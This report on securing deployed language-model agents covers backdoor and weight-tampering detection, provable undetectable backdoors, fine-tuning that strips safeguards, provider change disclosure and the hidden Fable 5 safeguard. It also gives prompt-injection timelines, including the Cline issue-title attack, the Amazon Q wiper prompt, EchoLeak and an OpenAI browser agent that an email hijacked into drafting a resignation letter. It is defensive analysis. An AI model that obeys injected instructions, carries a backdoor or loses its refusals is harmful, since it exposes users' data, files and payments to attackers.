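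A firm with a suspected trigger can study its effect inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used models that switched from English to French or German after certain phrases. Internal features separated prompts with these phrases from other prompts almost perfectly, and turning off some features suppressed the switch. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their method is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for finding a backdoor.

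LoRA adapters are easier to screen than whole models because an adapter's weights are exactly the change the firm wants to examine. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) presents a two-stage approach for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The tests of Microsoft's scanner also included backdoors created through LoRA fine-tuning.

### Looking for tampering in the weights themselves

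Zeng and colleagues also tried to detect their own attack, without looking for triggers. They made 114 edited versions of three models and collected 103 unedited public models. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 then audited every checkpoint separately. In each audit, the AI had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. It had no original model for comparison and no hints about the attack.

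The researchers also built a detector that applies logistic regression to five measurements from one of the model's last layers. Two of these measurements show whether any neuron has unusually large or small weights compared with the rest of the layer. The researchers fitted the detector on 151 of the checkpoints and tested it on the other 66.

The table's last column assumes that one in 100 of the models a firm examines contains such an edit, a figure invented for this example.

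| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 23% |
| Statistical detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 9% |

A flag from GPT-6 Astra is fairly strong evidence of an edit, since it wrongly flagged only one clean model. But it reached no decision on the other 102 clean models, so a firm that deployed only models it labeled clean would have deployed none of the clean models. Opus 5.5 correctly labeled 96 clean models as clean, but it also gave that label to 47 edited ones. If one model in 100 has an edit, a "clean" result from Opus 5.5 lowers the chance of an edit only from 1% to about 0.4%.

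The statistical detector has the highest detection rate, but it was tested least rigorously. It flagged three of 31 clean models, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 2% to 26%. The edited models used to test it were made from the same three original models, and with the same technique, as those used to fit it. Three of its five measurements are based directly on knowledge of how the attack works. A different kind of edit might not affect those three, and the other two alone produced false alarms on 32% of clean models.

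A firm that has the original weights can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones much better. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original. Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update. An edit of this kind makes large changes to a few neurons, while legitimate fine-tuning slightly changes most of the weights.

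Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons and fine-tuning moves each one's weights by a distance of 1. The total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, is √12,000, or about 110. If an attacker instead moves the weights of seven neurons by 41 each, the total is √(7 × 41²), or about 108. The totals are almost the same, but the largest movement of any one neuron's weights is 41 times as big in the tampered model. The firm should therefore compare the models neuron by neuron.

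This comparison won't catch every backdoor. Syros and colleagues planted theirs through fine-tuning, which is likely to spread the change over many weights, as legitimate training does. If the backdoor was already in the original, the comparison will show no difference.

### What the impossibility proof covers

The strongest argument against relying on any scanner is a mathematical proof. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will find, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

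In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount. Unaltered applications get the same decisions as they would from an honestly trained model.

One version of the backdoor uses digital signatures and can be added to any classifier. The altered digits act as a signature on the rest of the application, and the model changes its decision only if the signature is valid. Without the key, finding an input that activates the backdoor would require forging a signature. Even a tester who can send questions to both the original and the backdoored model can't feasibly find an input on which they differ, so testing the model's answers is not a practical way to detect this backdoor.

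That guarantee doesn't apply to a tester who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have a second result for this case, which covers two simple kinds of model. The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. A tester with the finished weights and all the training data still can't feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable, such as certain high-dimensional lattice problems.

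Both results concern classifiers, so neither directly covers a language model that runs an agent. The second applies only to a method called random Fourier features and to networks with a single hidden layer. Attackers would most likely use poisoned data to plant a backdoor in an agent, and Goldwasser and colleagues point to evidence that backdoors planted this way are probably detectable.

The proof rules out a general method that certifies any model as clean, but a scanner can still catch the backdoors that attackers know how to plant today. Most of the scanners' success so far comes from tests in which researchers planted the backdoors, and an attacker can study published scanners before choosing a method. A firm should therefore give more weight to a scan that finds a backdoor than to one that finds nothing.

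The proof doesn't affect hash checks, but a firm whose model had such a backdoor from the start has to reduce the backdoor's effect without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input, which could destroy the attacker's precise alterations. The firm has to know roughly how large those alterations are, and an attacker who expects the noise can make them larger. Noise is also unsuitable for invoices, because one altered digit can change the payment.

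### Harm without an attacker

A firm can also damage a model's safeguards by mistake. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described GRP-Obliteration, which reverses a training technique normally used to improve a model's behaviour. Training on one prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic, weakened the safeguards of 15 language models, according to Leung's *When agents lose their instincts*, an article for the security company Palo Alto Networks. The models became more willing to help with other kinds of harmful request, including violence and illegal activity, but still performed well on everyday tasks.

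The researchers weakened the safeguards on purpose, so the result shows how little training data is needed to weaken them, not how often it happens by accident. Leung says the risk comes from customising a model with the wrong training objective, and stresses that typing the prompt into a deployed model would not have this effect.

An accounts department could choose such an objective without realizing it. Suppose it fine-tunes the invoice agent to ask fewer unnecessary questions, and the training rewards every invoice that ends in a payment. The agent may learn that it loses a reward whenever it refuses anything. It would process ordinary invoices faster and score better on the firm's tests, but it might also be more likely to obey an instruction hidden in an invoice.

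Weakened safeguards are much easier to detect than a backdoor because they don't depend on a trigger. The firm can send the model the same 200 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and count the refusals. If the refusal rate falls from 95% to 85%, the difference is about 3.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The firm should run the same comparison with a set of injected invoices, because a model can keep refusing openly harmful requests and still become easier to hijack. Leung's article recommends Palo Alto Networks's own monitoring product for this problem, but the firm can run a before-and-after test without a special product.

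### After an alarm

If a firm runs its own model and the server won't start because the weights file no longer matches the approved digest, the firm should load its stored copy of the approved version and keep the changed file for study. The agent can then run again while the investigation continues, and the firm loses little if the change turns out to be harmless.

The next step is to find out who made the change and why. Zeng and colleagues advise customers to ask a supplier for the model's declared original, a list of modifications and evidence of any audits. The firm can check most explanations against the weights. If an engineer says the new file is only a quantised copy, each weight should have moved by no more than half a rounding step. With steps of 0.002, quantisation would not explain a weight that has moved by 0.05. If the engineer says the file is a fine-tuned version, a handful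 of neurons with very large changes would be suspicious.

The firm should also run recent invoices through both versions on an isolated machine and compare the decisions. This is the best use of the stored copy if the changed model has already been in service, because any trigger that has activated a backdoor is probably in the firm's records. If the versions disagree on 1% of a month's 10,000 invoices, a clerk has 100 to read, starting with those that involve new bank details. The comparison can't reveal a trigger the firm hasn't yet received.

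Next, the firm runs safety tests with the same harmful requests and injected invoices as before. A trigger scanner or an AI audit can add evidence, particularly if it finds something. But the firm can reject a change without proving that it is harmful. If nobody can account for the change, the firm can keep the old version, which worked well enough.

A customer of a closed API has fewer options. It can repeat its safety tests, and it can run old invoices through the model again and compare the decisions with those on record. It can return to the earlier version only if the provider still offers it.

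Rolling back works only if the stored copy is older than the tampering. If the backdoor came with the publisher's original, every copy has it, and the firm has to rely on limits that hold whatever the model does. Pogorelec reports that, besides least privilege and human approval, Microsoft recommends restricting outgoing network traffic. Rolling back also doesn't undo what the changed model has already done, so someone has to go through the agent's tool calls since the last successful check and look for payments to recall.

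## Must providers tell customers when a model changes?

A firm that rents a model from a provider can tell from the answers that something has changed, but usually only the provider knows what. The provider has few legal duties to disclose changes, and those are narrow, so what it must tell customers depends mainly on its own documentation and the contract.

### The case for disclosing every change

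Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects a model's answers, whatever its cause, because people build on a model once they have chosen it. Developers adjust their prompts to it, researchers publish results that others should be able to repeat, and regulators assess it once and then assume the provider will keep serving the same model.

Suppose the firm approved its invoice agent after a test in which it got 490 of 500 old invoices right. If the host then loads different weights, that 98% accuracy applies to a model the firm no longer uses. Without notices, the firm can only repeat the test on a schedule. If each test takes two working days, weekly testing takes 104 days a year. If the host announced its changes, the firm could test only after each one. At the average rate of changes in Chauvin and colleagues' field study, testing would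 take less than two days a year.

Notices would also shorten investigations. In the earlier example of a host that loads altered weights on a Friday evening, confirming what had happened took 48 of the 114 hours. A dated entry in a public changelog could reduce that to minutes. If a host normally announces its changes, a missing entry is useful too, because a change it didn't announce and can't explain is more likely to be tampering.

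Few hosts seem willing to go this far. Lambda, Nebius AI, xAI and Fireworks AI gave Chauvin and colleagues no explanation of suspected changes in the summer of 2025, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. These four accounted for 23 of the 37 suspected changes in the finished study. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

### The providers' objections

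Nebius's answer points to a practical difficulty. Providers work on their infrastructure all the time, and by Chauvin and colleagues' definition, new GPU software or different chips count as a change if using them changes the model's answers. A host that announced ten routine updates a week would send 520 notices a year, and customers would soon stop reading them.

The provider could avoid this by measuring each update's effect and announcing only the updates that change the model's answers by more than they normally vary. To measure the effect, it could use log-probability tracking, which Chauvin and colleagues suggest providers run in their own test suites, where it costs very little. This test could miss a backdoor, but a provider couldn't announce a backdoor it didn't know about anyway.

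Providers also have trade secrets to protect. Researchers have used log probabilities to work out a closed model's internal dimensions and part of its structure, so its maker has a good reason to withhold log probabilities. That reason hardly applies to a short notice that the serving software changed on 3 May and the answers shifted slightly. It applies even less to hosts of open-weight models, because the weights are already public.

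The hardest objection to answer is that if a provider announces exactly when a safeguard operates, people who want to get round it can test their requests against it. Anthropic used this argument in 2026 to explain why it had hidden a safeguard from users.

### What a pinned version promises

A pinned version is a model name that always refers to the same release. Providers also offer names that switch to a newer release when one comes out, so a firm that uses one can get a different model without changing anything itself.

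| Provider | Promise or advice for fixed names | Names that move | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use pinned versions and run your own tests | `chat-latest`, which OpenAI updates regularly | At least 6 months before most models retire, 3 for specialised variants, sometimes 2 weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Weights and configuration stay the same under one name | Short names for some models older than Claude 4.6 | A separate retirement schedule for each name |
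| Google | Stable models "usually don't change" | Names marked "latest" | 2 weeks by email before a "latest" name moves, and at least 2 weeks before a preview retires |

Anthropic makes the most specific promise. *Model IDs and versioning* says that the company never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing name, and that any new version gets a new name. That rules out hidden weight changes, but Anthropic reserves the right to change the software that serves the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each token. It warns that such updates occasionally alter a model's behaviour slightly, and tells customers who notice unexpected behaviour that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. That is probably true, but it doesn't tell customers whether an update took place, and Anthropic does not promise on that page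 to announce updates.

OpenAI once promised more about the stability of pinned models than it does now. A user in the forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes a 2023 statement in which the company said it would not change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs. OpenAI's *API Overview* now says only that the best way for customers to get consistent behaviour is to use pinned versions and run their own tests.

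OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. Three days later, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models received images and advised customers who use images to rerun their tests. The fix did not change the models' names. A firm that had tested either model on scanned invoices before the fix would have had out-of-date results, but OpenAI had at least told customers about the change.

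Google's wording for its stable models leaves room for exceptions, and its preview models are less stable. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Did gemini-3.1-pro-preview change in July 2026?*, a customer reports that the model had become less consistent at scoring short audio clips, even though the customer used a temperature of 0 and had not changed any settings since April. The customer asks whether Google had replaced the model under the same name, and whether any name always refers to the same model. Google advises using a specific stable model for most production software. Doing so would have reduced the customer's uncertainty but not removed it.

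Providers eventually retire even stable versions. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI told customers that it would shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 six months later, on 11 December. OpenAI's *Deprecations* allows for shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. Retirement is at least hard to miss, because requests for a retired model fail. Google Cloud's *Model versions*, for example, says they typically return an error. The firm has to approve a replacement, and six months is enough time to run old invoices through both models.

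Customers may also find it harder to check these promises themselves. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does not return log probabilities, so customers can't track them. It also doesn't accept a custom temperature, and the border-input method needs a very low one. A firm that moves from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra gets a much more capable model but has to rely more on OpenAI's changelog.

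### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers to detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. An older model answered the flagged requests, and users could see the switch. Anthropic treated requests about developing frontier language models differently. It wrote in the original system card, the document that describes a model's tests and safeguards, that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

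Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic gave three examples of how it might limit the model. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors push the model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of weights, as a LoRA adapter does. Only fine-tuning changes the weights, but in all three cases the user would get a worse answer with no explanation.

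Press accounts differ on how the original safeguard worked. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as a silent switch to a less capable model. But Anthropic's original passage ruled out a switch, and its revised *System Card* (2026) describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". The card doesn't identify which of the three methods Anthropic used.

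Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy, on page 13 of a 319-page document, but didn't tell users when it applied to their requests. Fable 5 had the safeguard from the first day, so a promise to keep a named version stable would not have prevented it. The lack of notice made answers harder to interpret, because a researcher who received poor code for training a model couldn't know whether Fable 5 had failed at the task or the safeguard had weakened the answer. Outside monitoring with one-letter test prompts would probably have missed the safeguard too, because those prompts have nothing to do with building language models.

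The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling". The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* considers the restriction legitimate but calls the decision to hide it a serious mistake.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. According to Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), the company explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, with very few false positives, and that it had wanted to release the model quickly. Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

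The argument about probing has some merit, since attackers can test their wording against a public injection detector in the same way. But Anthropic had already told its competitors that the safeguard existed, and a competitor with good engineers could have compared Fable 5's answers with another model's. Secrecy about individual requests would have slowed such a competitor only a little. Honest users had no reason to suspect a particular answer and no easy way to check it.

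Under the revised policy, Anthropic still restricts work such as building systems for training frontier models or designing AI chips, but users can see when it does so:

- In Anthropic's apps, the most recent Claude Opus model answers the flagged request, and the user learns which model it was.
- In the main API, the software blocks the request and returns a reason. Customers can choose to have another model answer instead, and the response then records the switch.
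- Some other interfaces always switch to the most recent Opus model, and record an event each time.

Anthropic updated its system card on 11 June and noted the revision in the changelog. But the update replaced the original passage, so anyone who wants the exact wording has to find a copy, such as the one in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

Visibility had a drawback. Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision in Fable 5's classifiers so that it could release the model sooner, which means they flag more harmless requests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, a safeguard stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. These figures cover all the safeguards, and an accounts department would trigger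 them far less often.

A stable name doesn't guarantee that the same model does all the work. A customer can request Fable 5 by its exact name and get part of the work from another model. If the replacement is always the latest Opus model, it will also change with each new release. The customer can see all of this in the responses, but only if its software keeps those records and someone looks at them.

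### What the US government demands

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires American defence and intelligence agencies to obtain more than notice of model changes. Section 2(c) tells them to ensure that no company or adversary can "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system that American forces depend on. It also covers the ability to disable or degrade such a system, or to prevent its use.

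The requirement concerns what a company could do, so a company might fail to meet it without changing anything. The memorandum's list of definitions doesn't include "materially modify", so it is unclear whether a new safety classifier or a lower numerical precision would count. The official summary, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), is broader because it omits "materially" and refers to any modification without prior approval. A company that had to seek approval for every software update would find it hard to run a shared service.

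Agencies may meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". Whoever runs the servers can still change the model, even if a clause forbids it. To remove that ability, an agency would have to run its own copy of the model and check the file each time the server loads it, as a firm can with an open-weight model.

The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the policy to become requirements in suppliers' contracts. Under Section 3(b) of the memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year. The memorandum doesn't directly benefit other customers, because it covers only national security work and creates no rights that a private party could enforce.

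The Pentagon was already in a related dispute with Anthropic over how far a supplier may control the use of its models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic objected to terms that would have let the Pentagon use the company's models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. In early June 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth rejected the company's petition to change the label, which left the dispute to the federal courts.

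Disclosing changes would not be enough to satisfy the memorandum or settle this dispute. Any company that hosts its own models can still change them and object to certain uses, even if it announces every update.

### European law and private contracts

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) comes closer to a duty to inform customers. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep its documentation up to date and make it available to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII requires the documentation to include the model's release date, architecture and number of parameters. But the article sets no deadline for telling customers about an update and does not require a notice for each one. It also exempts most open-source models from the documentation duty, so it offers little help to a firm that rents an open-weight model from a host.

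The act's rules for high-risk systems, which take effect in stages, go further. These systems serve sensitive purposes such as screening job applicants, and an ordinary invoice agent would probably not be one. Under Article 43, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The company that provides the system is responsible for this, but it may not know that the model inside has changed. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the company and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information the company needs to comply.

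A firm with an ordinary invoice agent can ask for similar terms. The contract could require dated notice of any change to the weights, numerical precision, system prompt or routing, and a record in every response of which model produced it. Anthropic's API already records a switch to another model, so such a record is feasible. The firm should also ask to keep the old version for a month after each change so it has time to run recent invoices through both. A small customer may not get all of this from a large provider, but competing hosts serve the same open-weight models, and the customer can choose a host that publishes its changes.

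## How quickly have real cases been found?

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of how long it took to find faults in its service, one in September 2025 and one in April 2026. All six faults were changes to how its models were served, and nobody had tampered with the weights. Anthropic's own staff introduced the faults, either by mistake or as a trade-off that users disliked.

| Serving change | Began | Ended | Days | How it came to light |
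|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers meant for much longer inputs | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 | User complaints |
| Servers occasionally produced wrong characters, such as Thai in English replies | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 | User complaints |
| A compiler bug sometimes dropped the most likely token | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 | Staff saw it in Haiku 3.5, users in Opus 3 |
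| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | User complaints |
| Claude Code kept discarding its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | User complaints |
| A new line in Claude Code's system prompt limited the length of replies | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | A wider set of tests |

The days run from the start of each fault to its repair, so they are longer than the time to detect. Users began complaining in early August 2025, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September. Anthropic therefore took about three weeks to decide that the complaints needed investigating and up to two more to explain them all. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, mentions a shorter fault, probably the one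 that produced wrong characters, which affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March 2026, when only the change in reasoning effort had gone out. It introduced the other two faults during the investigation. A message inside Claude Code explained the lower reasoning effort, so that change was never hidden. Anthropic took 34 days to change its mind about it, and that figure doesn't measure how long it took to find a fault.

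### Tests that passed and complaints that looked normal

The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when the user came back, but it kept clearing it at every turn. Finding the cause took more than a week, and two unrelated internal changes hid the bug from the people looking for it. According to InfoQ (2026), staff were also using different builds from customers. An accounts department could miss a similar bug if it tested its invoice agent only on fresh sessions with an empty memory.

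The compiler bug was even harder to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. A firm that replays a suspect invoice on a trusted copy of its model should therefore replay it many times before drawing a conclusion. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until August 2025, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic never managed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there anyway, which was sensible because going back had little downside.

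The limit on reply length had passed several weeks of testing before staff ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Drops this small are easy to miss because detecting them reliably takes many tasks. If a model passes 70% of a test's tasks, a tester needs nearly 3,800 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Testing the invoice agent takes fewer, because scores near 100% vary less by chance. If it gets 98% of old invoices right, about 600 invoices per version are enough to detect a fall to 95%.

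Complaints can be just as hard to interpret. The 2025 routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If users complained about one good answer in 1,000 and one bad answer in 50 (both rates are invented), a fault in 0.8% of answers would raise complaints by 15%, which could easily be a normal weekly fluctuation. If the fault affected 16% of answers, the level Anthropic recorded in the worst hour, complaints would quadruple.

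Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but did not connect them with a routine change it had made that day to how it distributed requests among its servers. The change had sent many more requests to the wrong servers. Reports also contradicted each other, because a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual. Plotting complaints and software changes on the same timeline would have made the connection easier to see, and a firm can do this for its own agent.

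An outside monitor would have struggled too. If a misrouted reply has a 30% chance of revealing the fault, the monitor would need about 1,250 requests for a 95% chance of noticing it, according to the formula for audits given earlier. At one request an hour, that would take 52 days, longer than the fault lasted. Tests of the API would not have found the 2026 faults, because those were in the products built around it.

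Customers had better evidence in their own records. According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms match. The accounts department could measure something similar by counting how often the agent looks up the purchase order before it sends an email.

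Another signal was that some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic believes this happened because discarding old reasoning also made Claude Code reprocess text it could otherwise have reused.

### What the delays suggest about weight changes

If an attacker had altered the weights instead, Anthropic's investigators would have had less evidence. They were able to compare the complaints with a list of their own software changes, although they did so late, but a secret edit would not have been on that list. A backdoor that affected one supplier's invoices would probably not have raised the number of complaints.

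A digest check at every load catches a swapped weight file at once, although it would have passed during all six of Anthropic's faults. A provider that verifies its files can therefore detect a swap faster than the estimate of days or weeks. Detection would probably take longer than that for anyone who relies on complaints.

Changes that make a model behave strangely in public are found much faster. According to xAI, someone altered the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorisation early on 14 May 2025. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Users on the social network X pointed this out the same day, and xAI explained the cause the next day. In February 2025, users had found another unapproved instruction by asking Grok about its prompt. The instruction was to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading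 misinformation, and xAI removed it after users drew attention to it. Both were conspicuous serving changes. An instruction to trust one supplier's new bank details would not have attracted the same public attention.

### Flaws that researchers reported

Many well-known cases of prompt injection are flaws that researchers found and reported. These cases have no detection time because there was no known attack to detect, but they show how long repairs take.

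EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found that an attacker could use hidden instructions to extract this data without the victim clicking on anything. The Decoder (2025) reports that Microsoft was warned in January 2025 and released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Aim says it published nothing until the repair was complete, which took five months. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers were affected. During those months, customers didn't know about the flaw and couldn't have fixed it, so their only protection was any limit they had already placed on what Copilot could read.

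Some AI developers search for such flaws before anyone reports them. VentureBeat describes an automated attacker at OpenAI that tries an injection on a simulated agent, then uses the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it. The attacker found that an email could make OpenAI's browser agent write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

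An attack on Amazon Q, a coding agent, reached customers but failed. The attacker put a prompt in the agent's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, to make the agent delete the user's files and cloud resources. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports the attacker's claim of first submitting a change on 13 July 2025. Amazon released the tampered version on 17 July. By then, users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running.

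Accounts differ on how long the tampered version went unnoticed. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July, six days after the release, and a clean version followed the next day. But Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* dates the fix to two days after the release. That would fit the 19 July date that AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) gives for Amazon's security bulletin. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how long a working attack of this kind would go unnoticed, because users would have noticed missing files within hours.

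### From an issue title to a stolen token

A successful attack in early 2026 on Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent, is unusually well documented. Cline had set up Claude to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) posted on its GitHub page. Anyone could post an issue, its title went straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline starts using Claude to sort issues |
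| 1 January 2026 | Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reports the flaw privately |
| 28 January | Someone posts an issue with an injection in its title and closes it about five minutes later |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly builds fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the vulnerable software within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that stolen credentials still work, and Khan warns Cline |
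| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old credentials |
| 17 February | Someone uses a stolen credential to publish a tampered version of Cline's command-line program |

The injection told Claude to install a package before dealing with the issue. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an attacker could then expose the tokens that Cline uses to publish its software. Installing the package runs the attacker's code, which puts more than 10 gigabytes of junk in Cline's cache, a store of files that later builds reuse. GitHub deletes the genuine files to make room, and the attacker replaces them with doctored ones. When the nightly build loads the doctored files, it exposes the tokens.

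The date of 28 January comes from Bargury (2026), *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, who recovered the deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes this route as one an attacker could have used but does not confirm that anyone did. Bargury's reconstruction is probably right, though, because the strange build failures began three days after the issue appeared and Khan recognised them as typical of a tampered cache.

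If so, the injection went undetected for at least 12 days, until Khan published the flaw, and 20 days passed before anyone used the stolen token. The issue was open for about five minutes. Claude processed its original title as soon as it appeared, but a person who checked new issues every hour would have found only a closed issue with the harmless title "user error".

Khan noticed the build failures from outside the company because Cline's build records are public. Cline had the same records, and Khan had explained what to look for in his first report on 1 January. He followed up with two more emails and a direct message to the chief executive, but received only a ticket number. The flaw remained open for 39 days after the first report, although removing it took half an hour. Cline later called its response time unacceptable and promised fixed deadlines for handling such reports.

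Bargury thinks the attacker learned the method from tests Khan had run in a public copy of Cline's repository. The tampered version only installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, although the attacker could have done far more damage with the same access. The attacker may therefore have been a bug hunter showing what was possible.

Cline's repair failed because, when staff replaced the publishing tokens on 9 February, they deleted the wrong one for npm, the catalogue from which developers install Cline's program. They checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the stolen one. The anonymous warning the next day was correct, but Cline dismissed it. The company now tests whether old credentials have stopped working. A firm whose invoice agent has followed an injected instruction should run the same test on the old version of every password and key the agent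 could reach.

The tampered version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and Cline published a clean one at 11:23 a.m. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours. The number of affected machines may be lower, because one machine can download a package more than once.

The attacker changed only a small settings file, adding a line that installed OpenClaw. The main program was identical to the one in the previous version, so checking its hash would not have helped. A signature check covering every file in the package would have detected the change. Cline has since started publishing a signed record that links each version to its source code.

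### Logs that are missing or off limits

Bargury could date the injection only because an outside archive had kept a copy of the deleted issue. The attacker had also deleted the scripts that did the damage, and some of them seem to be lost. A firm whose agent reads private email has no such archive. If it kept its logs for only a week, it would have lost its records of the start of the Cline attack and of most of Anthropic's faults by the time anyone looked, whereas ninety days of logs would have covered all of them.

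Privacy rules can prevent investigators from using records that already exist. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback. It says this prevented engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the 2025 faults. Anthropic has kept the restriction to protect customers while building tools that should let engineers investigate complaints without weakening privacy.

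The accounts department has the same conflict on a smaller scale, since its invoices contain bank details and its emails may contain more sensitive information. Storing only hashes, as OWASP allows, would solve the privacy problem but make it impossible to replay a suspect invoice. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full text, let two named people open it during an investigation, and give clerks a button that attaches the invoice, the agent's reply and its tool calls to a complaint. The button helps most because it gives the investigator an example to replay instead of a vague description of the agent's behavior.

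Someone also has to be responsible for responding to alarms. At Cline, a private report, several emails and a set of failed builds all reached the company, but nobody acted on them. Responding to an alarm about the invoice agent could be the job of the security team, the accounts department or the developers who built the agent, and each may assume that another is dealing with it. The firm should name one person and a deputy, and test the arrangement by sending a report to the published address.

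### The 72-hour claim

According to a widely repeated figure, about two-thirds of successful prompt injections go undetected for more than 72 hours, which suggests that long delays are normal. Logan Kelly, in a blog post for Waxell, a company that sells software for blocking forbidden actions by agents, credits the figure to the Center for Internet Security's 2026 report, which he says also describes a 340% rise in attempted attacks within a year.

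Neither figure appears in the Center for Internet Security's press release, on its summary page or in Help Net Security's article about the report. Kelly attributes them to industry threat intelligence from the last quarter of 2025 but gives no company, sample size or method. The post is also inconsistent about the source of the finding that about two-thirds of organisations lack dedicated defences, crediting VentureBeat in one place and the Center's report in another. The 72-hour figure is not reliable enough for planning unless someone produces the data behind it.

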